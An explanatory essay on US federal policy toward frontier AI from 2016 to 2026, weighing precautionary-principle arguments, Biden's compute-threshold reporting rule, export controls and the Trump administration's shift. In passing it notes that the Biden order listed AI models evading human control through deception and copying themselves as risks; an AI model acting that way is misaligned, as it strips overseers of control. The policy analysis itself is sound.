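# Do US government statements favour caution about frontier AI development, and how are these positions formed?

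## What counts as an official position and what counts as caution

Frontier models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable systems of their time. American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the strongest ones. Congress has passed no general statute on their safety, so federal policy consists mostly of what presidents and their departments say, sign and ask companies to do.

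In 2026 US policy on frontier AI seemed inconsistent. In September President Donald Trump dismissed a call from the heads of several AI companies to slow down, saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Yet in June his Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two new Anthropic models, and OpenAI had limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models under what RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes as pressure from the administration.

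These actions are consistent because caution can take more than one form. A government can refuse to slow AI development and still control who gets access to a finished model.

### Who speaks for the government, and with what force

An official position is a view expressed by a person or body with authority to speak or act for the government, either in words or through a policy instrument such as an order or a licence rule. The president and White House offices, such as the Office of the National Cyber Director, have this authority. Departments have it within their own fields, such as export controls for Commerce and banks for Treasury. Technical agencies that test and measure also have it, including the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. Congress expresses an official position when it passes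 a law, but a single senator's view is not one.

Officials and departments do not always agree, and their responsibilities shift. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become a central figure in AI policy without overseeing any AI testing, and that he and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, disagreed about how to respond to new models. A department can also act alone. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the government's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls on Anthropic and did not need to. One secretary's view is therefore weak evidence of the government's position, even when that secretary has the power to act on it.

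The form of a statement matters as much as the speaker. A remark to reporters has the least legal weight. Trump made one of his September comments at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and it did not oblige anyone to act. A spoken statement can have more legal weight when the president is instructing an official rather than giving an opinion. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* lists the oral directive among the instruments presidents use.

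A strategy document sets out aims and assigns tasks to agencies. It is better evidence of settled policy than an official's remark, because several offices have usually argued over the wording. However, it cannot bind a company until an agency follows it up with a rule, a contract or a grant.

An executive order is a written directive from the president. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. Courts review orders using a three-part test from a 1952 Supreme Court case. Under this test, the president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has decided otherwise. Orders tend to address officials, so they affect companies mainly through what those officials then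 do. A later president can generally revoke them.

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to show certain models to the government before release and expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order invokes no statute, and that without one the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing, though declining to do so may still have been a policy choice.

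A voluntary commitment is a promise made by a company. Breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself, though the company may lose a contract or some goodwill. Such a promise is only weakly voluntary if the company makes it while the government is deciding on its licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Commerce eased the controls on one of Anthropic's models, its letter recorded the company's commitment to work with the government on releases.

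A statute has the most weight. It binds both companies and officials, and it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. A statute can also make less formal documents binding. The June controls were set out in a letter to one company, which was binding because Commerce claimed authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of the law as novel. The letter took two products off the market. Publicity is a poor guide to legal force, since the September remarks were reported worldwide but bound no one.

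### The precautionary principle and its critics

Regulators were debating how cautious to be long before AI, mostly about chemicals, drugs and the environment. The debate centres on the precautionary principle, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein traces to German environmental policy of the 1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he distinguishes a weak form of the principle from a strong one.

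The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no reason to postpone protection. The standard example is the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where damage may be serious or irreversible, governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before taking cost-effective measures. The United States was among the 172 countries that adopted it (Sachs, 2011, *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*). The strong form shifts the burden of proof from the public to whoever proposes a risky activity. Under the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, the proposer has to show that the activity is safe.

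Precautionary measures range from weak to strong, so two governments can be equally worried about a technology and choose very different tools. Sunstein borrows a list from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, that runs from merely permitting regulation under uncertainty, through safety margins and a duty to use the best available technology, to prohibition until the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk. Sunstein adds that a duty to disclose risks can be precautionary too.

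Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He calls it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will act, so an official who endorses it concedes little. American officials have long taken roughly this position. In 2002 John Graham, then the White House's chief reviewer of regulations, said that the government supported precautionary approaches to managing risk but recognised no universal precautionary principle, which he compared to a unicorn.

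Sunstein's main objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle is that delay also harms people. Long testing of a new medicine protects patients from a bad drug but also keeps a good one from patients who need it, a problem known as "drug lag". A ban on nuclear power may push a country toward coal. If the principle forbids every step that might cause serious harm, it also forbids holding back when that might cause serious harm. Sunstein concludes that the strong principle gives no guidance, and that it seems to give some only because people focus on one risk and overlook the others.

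Sachs replies that the strong principle, properly stated, is a presumption that a company can rebut. It applies only to serious threats, and the company has to show that the risk is acceptable, not that it is zero. American law already works this way in some areas. No one may sell a new drug in the United States until its maker has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration that it is safe and effective, and the country still has a very inventive drug industry. Sachs contrasts this with the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, under which the government had to prove that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk and restricted only five chemicals in 35 years. Some safe products will be held back if the company bears the burden of proof, and some dangerous ones will get through if the government does.

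This refutes the charge of paralysis, since drug regulators do reach decisions. It is less effective against the objection about drug lag, because an industry can thrive while patients die waiting for a medicine. Sachs also concedes that the strong principle does not suit every risk.

Both sides of the argument have carried over to AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for putting the burden on AI developers because they have most of the information about their products and ought to understand the dangers before selling them. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, answer that every revolutionary technology carries some risk, so the strictest version would forbid transformative AI for the foreseeable future. They would rather the government spend heavily now on expertise, testing and legal authority, so that it can regulate well if the need becomes clear.

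### A worked example

Suppose that releasing a model now brings 10 units of benefit and carries a 1% chance of a serious loss. If the loss would be 500 units, the expected loss is 0.01 × 500 = 5, which is less than the benefit. A regulator who weighs expected loss against benefit therefore allows the release. A regulator who applies the strong precautionary rule makes the developer wait, because the developer has not shown that the model is safe. If the loss would be 2,000 units, the expected loss is 20, and both regulators hold the model back. The first regulator's decision changes at a loss of 1,000 units, where the expected loss equals the benefit.

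Much of the dispute over AI is about the two inputs, the probability and the size of the loss. If the loss stays at 500 and the probability rises from 1% to 3%, the expected loss becomes 15, enough to reverse the first regulator's decision. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Trump called the dire warnings about AI exaggerated. He was disputing an input, and could still use the same decision rule as the people he was dismissing.

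When the evidence doesn't settle whether a model's expected harm outweighs its benefit, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose experts agree only that the probability of a loss of 500 is between 0.5% and 3%. The expected loss is then between 2.5 and 15, a range that includes the benefit of 10. The developer can release the model if the government must prove that the harm outweighs the benefit, but not if the developer must prove that the benefit outweighs the harm. Sachs explicitly allows for the second arrangement, which is a strong precautionary rule with a cost-benefit test inside it.

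A short delay may pass an expected-value test that an indefinite delay fails. For example, if a month of checking reduces the benefit by 1 unit and catches half of the dangerous models, with no false alarms, then with a loss of 500 the expected net value rises from 5 to a little over 6. An official could favour pre-release testing on this basis while rejecting the strong precautionary principle.

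Some people would reject the arithmetic itself. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble loses slightly less on average. Others argue that human extinction is an infinite loss, which outweighs any finite benefit however small the probability. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it settles much. They argue that authoritarian states would continue the research if democracies stopped, and that a powerful AI system might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, which would be a nearly infinite benefit.

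The example also assumes that waiting is safe, which may be wrong. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause during a period of very fast AI progress. In its benchmark case, a one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard, the total danger over the period, by 0.117. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and after about 16 months a pause does more harm than good, because existing AI models are dangerous by then and pausing prolongs exposure to them. The 16-month figure is not a forecast, since late pauses look better if stronger models speed up safety research. But the result does show that someone who fears AI greatly could still oppose a particular pause because of its timing.

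### Five questions for any official statement

Two statements can both sound cautious and have very little in common. Five questions help to place them.

1. What would the measure slow? It might delay the training of more capable models (development), the date on which a finished model becomes available (release), or its spread to other countries. Trump's September refusal was about development, while the June controls were about access to models that already existed.

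2. Which risk does the speaker have in mind? Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June controls by the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Reuters (2026). An official can act on that fear and have no opinion on whether AI might escape human control.

3. What triggers action? A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Developers can plan for it in advance, but it is only a rough proxy for danger. A test of what the model can do gets closer to the danger and needs a working model to examine. Executive Order 14409 calls for a test of this second kind, covering cyber capabilities, with a classified threshold.

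4. Who bears the burden of proof? A licence requirement puts it on the company, which must wait for a yes. A review with a time limit puts it largely on the examiners, if the company is free to go ahead once the days run out.

5. Does the measure bind, on paper and in practice? OpenAI said it did not want government control of early access to become the long-term default, and went along with it all the same. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework that followed from the June order "voluntary" in name only: companies in practice need approval that no law requires. Just Security suggests a less coercive reason for complying, which is that leading firms gain from a scheme that lets them help choose who gets early access to the best models.

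## 2016 to 2024: from promotion by default to reporting rules for the largest models

Before 2023, the federal government placed no special duties on companies that built general-purpose AI, and officials said they wanted more of the technology. By the end of 2024, the largest developers had to report to the Commerce Department, and two of them were letting a government institute test their models before release. None of the three presidents who contributed to this change asked an American company to delay training a model or to make it smaller.

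### The early default

The Obama White House made the first detailed statement. Its science office held five public workshops in 2016 and collected 161 written comments. That October, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies, published the conclusions in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be a mistake, and preferred to adapt the rules that already covered products such as cars and aircraft. The council largely agreed. If anything, the administration thought there was too little AI. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economic adviser, said his biggest worry was "that we do not have enough of [it]".

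The council considered whether machines might one day escape human control and concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It gave two reasons. First, it expected general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, to be decades away, and very unlikely within 20 years according to the covering letter. Second, it thought the right near-term policies were almost identical whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to fix existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on the longer term.

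The second reason depends on the first. Optimists and pessimists can agree on preparatory work while a dangerous system is decades off, but once one might be a single training run away, pessimists want somebody to check it first and optimists may not. In 2016, even people who worried about long-term risk were pleased. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from a research nonprofit devoted to that risk, called the result "very promising", citing the council's support for research on longer-term capabilities.

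In one of its 23 recommendations, the council asked industry to keep the government informed of general progress in AI, including whether major milestones were likely soon. Most basic research was still being published openly, but the council warned that competition could make companies more secretive and progress harder to follow. Companies were free to ignore the request, but seven years later President Biden made something close to it a legal duty.

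President Trump's first administration kept the emphasis on promoting AI and added a warning against caution. Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, on American leadership in AI, told agencies to give priority to AI research, open up federal data and train workers. It also asked the White House budget office for guidance on regulation. The budget director, Russell Vought, issued that guidance in November 2020 as memorandum M-21-06, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, which told agencies that they must "avoid a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard".

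The memorandum gives two reasons: society would lose the benefits of AI, and the country might lose its position as global leader. The second reason was added after the January draft. Federal Times' *How the government wants agencies to regulate AI* (2020) quotes that draft, in which the sentence mentions only the lost benefits.

Vought ruled out roughly Sunstein's strong form of the precautionary principle. He allowed "narrowly tailored" rules against specific, identifiable risks and set an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a harm is unacceptable if its expected costs exceed the expected benefits. Agencies were to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, and presumably to permit it if it reduced the risk people already faced. They were to consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary, which put the burden of proof on the regulator.

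M-21-06 shows what the White House believed about AI regulation in 2020, but it is weaker evidence about frontier models than its wording suggests. Vought confined it to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specialised tasks, although OpenAI had released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, five months earlier. The memorandum therefore doesn't show that the White House had thought about the systems now in dispute. It also had little practical effect. Vought told agencies to list the statutes that would let them regulate AI, but the Center for American Progress (2024) found that they generally failed to do so, with the notable exception of the Department of Health and Human Services.

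### Slowing a rival

Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research each year to reach $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by working with allies to restrict sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The commissioners also asked for better testing of military AI, but the danger they stressed throughout the report was that the United States would fall behind.

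The Biden administration acted on this in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the equipment and expertise for making them. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said in a speech the month before that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) likewise describes the purpose of the restrictions as holding back Beijing's effort to dominate AI.

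Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation on specialised chips, so a developer that cannot buy them has to train a smaller model or wait. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, soon offered Chinese customers a chip that fell just under the controls' limits, and Commerce tightened the rule a year later. The controls were the only federal measure of the period designed to slow the training of more capable models, and they applied to foreign developers. They reduced American chip companies' sales but did not hurt American AI developers.

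The chip rule also shows that officials already regarded limiting computing power as a practical way to hold back AI. A year later, they set a computing-power threshold for American developers, but companies that exceeded it only had to file a report.

### Promises from the companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of stronger systems for six months. The White House sought promises from the companies rather than a pause. In May 2023 it brought in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and told them to return within a month with ideas for rules to govern their industry, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile of Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who ran Biden's AI policy. Reed's office then worked with the companies on a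 text.

Seven companies signed up in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models internally and externally before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. They also promised to publish what their models could and could not do and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Several of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple in 2024.

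The companies promised to test their models, but the commitments set no standard that a model had to meet before release. A company could find something worrying in its tests and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. According to the profile of Reed, some critics called the commitments toothless, and officials answered that this was what they could get in a month. That is a fair defence of the speed, but it doesn't answer the criticism about enforcement. The administration had already begun work on something with more legal weight.

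### How the order's reporting rule worked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Its 36 pages in the Federal Register cover subjects from civil rights and privacy to immigration and the government's own use of AI. Section 4.2 sets out the duties on developers of the largest models in about one page.

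Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. Among other things, the act lets the president demand reports and records from any person, including for studies of what the industrial base can do. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce said that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and security software already use AI and will need the strongest models to stay competitive. The government therefore has to know who is building such models, how reliable they are and how well their makers protect them. Because Commerce relied on a power to collect information, the rule could only require reporting.

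The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and a wide range of uses. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example is close to the scenario that the Obama council had thought should hardly affect policy. A model with safeguards still meets the definition.

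Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in until Commerce could write better criteria. Reporting applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also covered large computing clusters, defined as machines in one data centre with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second.

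A company above the line for models had to tell the government three kinds of thing:

- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it secured them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and what the company had done about the results.

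The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

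In January 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed that companies report every quarter any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies shared the work equally. That is roughly two months of one employee's time. The proposal was not final when Biden left office, and his successor rescinded the whole order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

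### Which models crossed the line

A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will need reporting. The usual approximation is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The 6 comes from the way training works. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working backwards through the model to correct the error costs about twice as much, which is another four. Commerce's proposed rule counts in the same way, treating a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations.

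Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. This is 10% below the reporting threshold for models, so the developer would have nothing to report under it. The same model would cross the threshold if trained on 33.4 trillion tokens, as would a model with 556 billion parameters trained on the original 30 trillion.

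A developer knows before paying for training whether the model will have to be reported. But a version just above the threshold and one just below it would be nearly indistinguishable in use, and only the first would trigger a report. The threshold also ignores efficiency, so a company that found a way to train an equally capable model with half the computation could avoid reporting a model that was just as dangerous. The order's drafters evidently expected some of these problems, because they told Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly.

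The order's threshold for clusters fits its threshold for models fairly well, because it covered facilities that could train a reportable model in roughly a month. A cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, running at that maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the maximum, so the same training would take about 29 days.

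In September 2024, nearly a year after Biden signed the order, Commerce stated that the reporting threshold for models "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". The rule would therefore mostly apply to the next generation of models. That was sensible for an early-warning system, but it also meant that companies could keep selling and improving their existing products without reporting on them.

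### Who wrote the order

The White House was alarmed about AI and in a hurry when it drafted the order. In April 2023 Biden saw a demonstration of ChatGPT and faked videos of himself, according to *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). That spring Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and colleagues from his nonprofit told Reed that new models would soon be able to exploit software flaws instantly and clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed later chaired a meeting on AI, scheduled three times a week, with the heads of the national security, economic and science offices. Biden told his staff, "We can't move at a normal government pace" (Boak and O'Brien, *Biden signing new AI order*, 2023).

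These officials had different fears. The profile of Reed describes a national security staff preoccupied with Chinese and Russian military AI, and economic officials who worried that foreign governments would copy American rules and stifle American companies. Reed was as worried about scammers as about home-made bioweapons. These differences help explain why the order covers so many subjects and why so little of it concerns frontier models. Barack Obama also took part. His aides told Landers and Barr that he met industry leaders, advocates and academics on the administration's behalf and pressed the companies on security and discrimination.

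Congressional hearings were a source of ideas. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing models above a certain level of capability, but the White House did not adopt the idea. In September Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, testified and made six recommendations. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later complained that all six had ended up in the executive order.

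RAND's part in the drafting is the best-documented case of outside influence. Drawing mostly on Politico's reporting, Cruz wrote in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting rule (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling colleagues, shortly before the signing, that RAND's analyses had informed the coming order and new export controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given RAND $16 million that year for work on AI risks and related fields. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Matheny was a trustee of the body that oversees the company.

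*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the same foundation, Open Philanthropy, was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon argued that this network pushed Washington to focus on long-term risks at the expense of other problems. One White House adviser, Ben Buchanan, had come from a Georgetown University centre that depended almost entirely on the foundation's money. Georgetown kept paying him while he was at the White House, and the government reimbursed the university.

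All of them rejected the implication. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that the institute had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes another answer, that RAND exists to do research and share it. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that the organisation had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. He also pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law, which the Obama council had recommended in 2016 as a way to bring technical knowledge into government.

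RAND probably shaped the wording of section 4, but the evidence that a donor bought the policy is much weaker. Alstott had made his recommendations in public, the companies had already agreed to similar testing in July, and Reed's team had its own reasons to want information. The rule also seems unlikely to have protected established companies from competitors, because a few hundred hours of paperwork would not stop a firm that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. Money may well have affected which concerns a competent technical draft was ready to address when the White House wanted one quickly.

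### Testing without a veto

Two days after the signing, the United States joined 27 other countries, including China, and the European Union in issuing the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. The signatories agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintended. This was strong language for an official American position, and very different from the view of 2016. But the declaration committed the country to very little, because the governments promised only to study the risks together and to develop policies that could differ between countries.

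At the summit the administration also announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, an agency that writes standards and carries out measurements but has no power to license products. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their abilities in biology, cyberattack and software development. They gave their findings to each model's developer, which decided how to respond.

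Open-weight models posed a harder problem because anyone can download and alter them, and nobody can recall the copies. Biden's order had asked the Commerce Department to study them, and the department's telecommunications agency reported in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out ever restricting them, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. The default was therefore to allow release. An official applying the precautionary principle could have used the same findings to argue for waiting, since release cannot be reversed. The agency gave more weight to the benefits of open models for researchers and smaller companies.

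Biden's last major statement on the subject, a national security memorandum of October 2024, combined promotion and testing. In it, he told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and called for more skilled immigrants, more computing infrastructure and better protection against theft. He made the AI Safety Institute the main point of contact for companies and asked it to test at least two frontier models before release, if their developers agreed. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for cyber and nuclear risks. An accompanying framework banned some government uses, such as taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but placed no comparable ban on private developers.

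### Objections from both sides

Cruz thought the order went much too far. In his letter to RAND, he called it a plan to control AI development and, through it, what Americans could see and say. He predicted that it would "preemptively discourage AI innovation and protect powerful and established AI companies". He misdescribed part of the rule when he wrote that companies had to show how well their models conformed to NIST's standards. The order required them to report test results and set no standard for passing. Commerce also expected the rule to cover 15 companies at most, rather than every developer. His worry about where the rule might lead is more plausible, because Commerce could redefine the technical conditions without going back to Congress, and an agency that collects safety reports may eventually want to act on them.

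A narrower objection concerned the order's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, drew attention to Biden's use of a Cold War defence law to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI. The law was an awkward fit because the Commerce Department had to present questions about whether a model could copy itself as part of preparing the defence industry. Still, the law's wording on gathering information is broad, and no court ruled on whether it covered these requirements before the order lapsed.

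When Trump revoked the order, Government Technology noted that some experts had instead argued that it did not go far enough to regulate AI. The order's text gives this view some support. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day, and it did not have to report anything about a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. RAND's own researchers warned in 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and they advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

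### Whether any of it slowed development

These instruments do not appear to have delayed the training of any American model. The commitments and the testing agreements dealt with models close to release, and companies could continue training while they filed the reports required by the reporting rule. Testing may have taken up some of the companies' time before a release, but the government could not make them wait for its findings. The institutes published their evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released it.

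Officials also did not describe slower progress as a goal. Biden's order says that the speed of AI's advance "compels the United States to lead". One use Commerce listed for its reports was deciding "whether action is necessary to stimulate development" of dual-use models. When it announced the rule, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the United States "continues to foster innovation while safeguarding against potential abuses". A company could reasonably read these statements as encouragement to develop AI, subject to conditions.

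The measures were cautious in a more limited sense. Sunstein counts a duty to disclose risks among precautionary tools, and Biden imposed one before anyone had shown that a frontier model had caused a catastrophe. Six months' notice of a very large training run would also have given officials time to object to it. This resembles the course Winter and Bullock recommend, but the Biden administration lacked the legal authority they also ask for. If a report had revealed a plainly dangerous model, section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to stop it, and officials would have had to persuade the company or find another law. In June 2026 a different administration, worried about some models, turned to export control law.

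## January 2025 to March 2026: the turn against precaution

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended the duty to report very large training runs. Counsel Stack, an online edition of federal law, lists it as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many Biden directives at once.

Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order is less than two pages long, and its central sentence makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears once, in the title of the revoked order.

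The new order placed no duties on companies. It required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify actual or possible obstacles to US dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures where the law allowed, and grant exemptions in the meantime. A safeguard could therefore be considered for removal without proof that it was an obstacle. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

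Some of the old caution survived this review. In new guidance issued in April, the budget office still told agencies to keep strong safeguards for civil rights and privacy and to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). The government therefore remained fairly careful about the AI it bought, but it gave up advance notice of the largest training runs.

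### Vance's argument in Paris

Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign leaders at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

He argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". His main example was the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which he said burdens small firms with endless compliance costs and has led some to block European users. He expected the United States, which had kept an open regulatory environment, to attract more than half of the roughly $700 billion of global AI spending in 2028.

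Vance also questioned the motives of people who ask for rules. He said the loudest demands very often come from companies that already lead the market. When such a company requests a safety regulation, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company.

Vance's speech mostly implies the third part of the case, that heavy rules would let rivals take the lead. He said that the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead, and that choosing to "hold ourselves back" would alter the country's future. He did not describe how a rival would overtake the United States. The White House made the point directly that July in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), stating that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

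Vance promised a plan that would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", much as Vought had told agencies to do in 2020. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, welcomed the speech as a full-throated rejection of regulation based on the precautionary principle. That fairly describes what Vance said about building AI, but he was more cautious about who should have it. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence and surveillance. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to block adversaries' access to dangerous capabilities. He ended by citing the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, saying that such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty in the right ones.

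### How well the argument holds up

Whether the claim about a young industry holds depends on the rule. The GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, but the reporting rule that Trump had just stopped would have applied only to the few largest developers, not to startups building products on someone else's model. American AI had also grown quickly during the roughly 15 months that Biden's order was in force. The White House made a better objection in the Action Plan, that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". Cruz had worried about the same thing, but nobody can now check this prediction about later rules.

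Vance's point about incumbents is economically sound, because compliance often costs a small firm about as much as a large one. A rule that costs $2 million a year takes 20% of a startup's $10 million budget but 0.02% of a $10 billion budget. A threshold that exempts small developers removes most of that disadvantage. The leading companies also did not take the positions Vance suggested. Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*, reported that Altman, who had proposed licensing to the Senate in 2023, saw no need for further restrictions in Europe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" to address the challenges of AI more fully. Even if a company would gain from a rule, that is a reason to read its proposal closely, which is all Vance literally asked for.

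The strength of the argument about rivals depends on how long a rule delays developers and how large their lead is. If American developers are six months ahead, a rule that delays every new model by six months eliminates their lead, while a 30-day test before release leaves about five months of it. The test may set them back by less than 30 days, because a developer can train its next model in the meantime. Rules that require companies to guard their model weights protect the lead by making the weights harder to steal. Competition with rivals is therefore a strong argument against a unilateral pause in training, which no president had proposed, but a much weaker one against testing. Amodei's statement named both the need for democracies to stay ahead and the risks of AI as subjects for the next summit.

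European officials replied that people will not use AI they distrust. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that "AI needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", although she also promised to cut red tape. The White House later conceded part of this in the Action Plan, where it blamed the slow uptake of AI in fields such as healthcare partly on distrust and on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Well-chosen rules might solve both problems.

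### Refusing global governance

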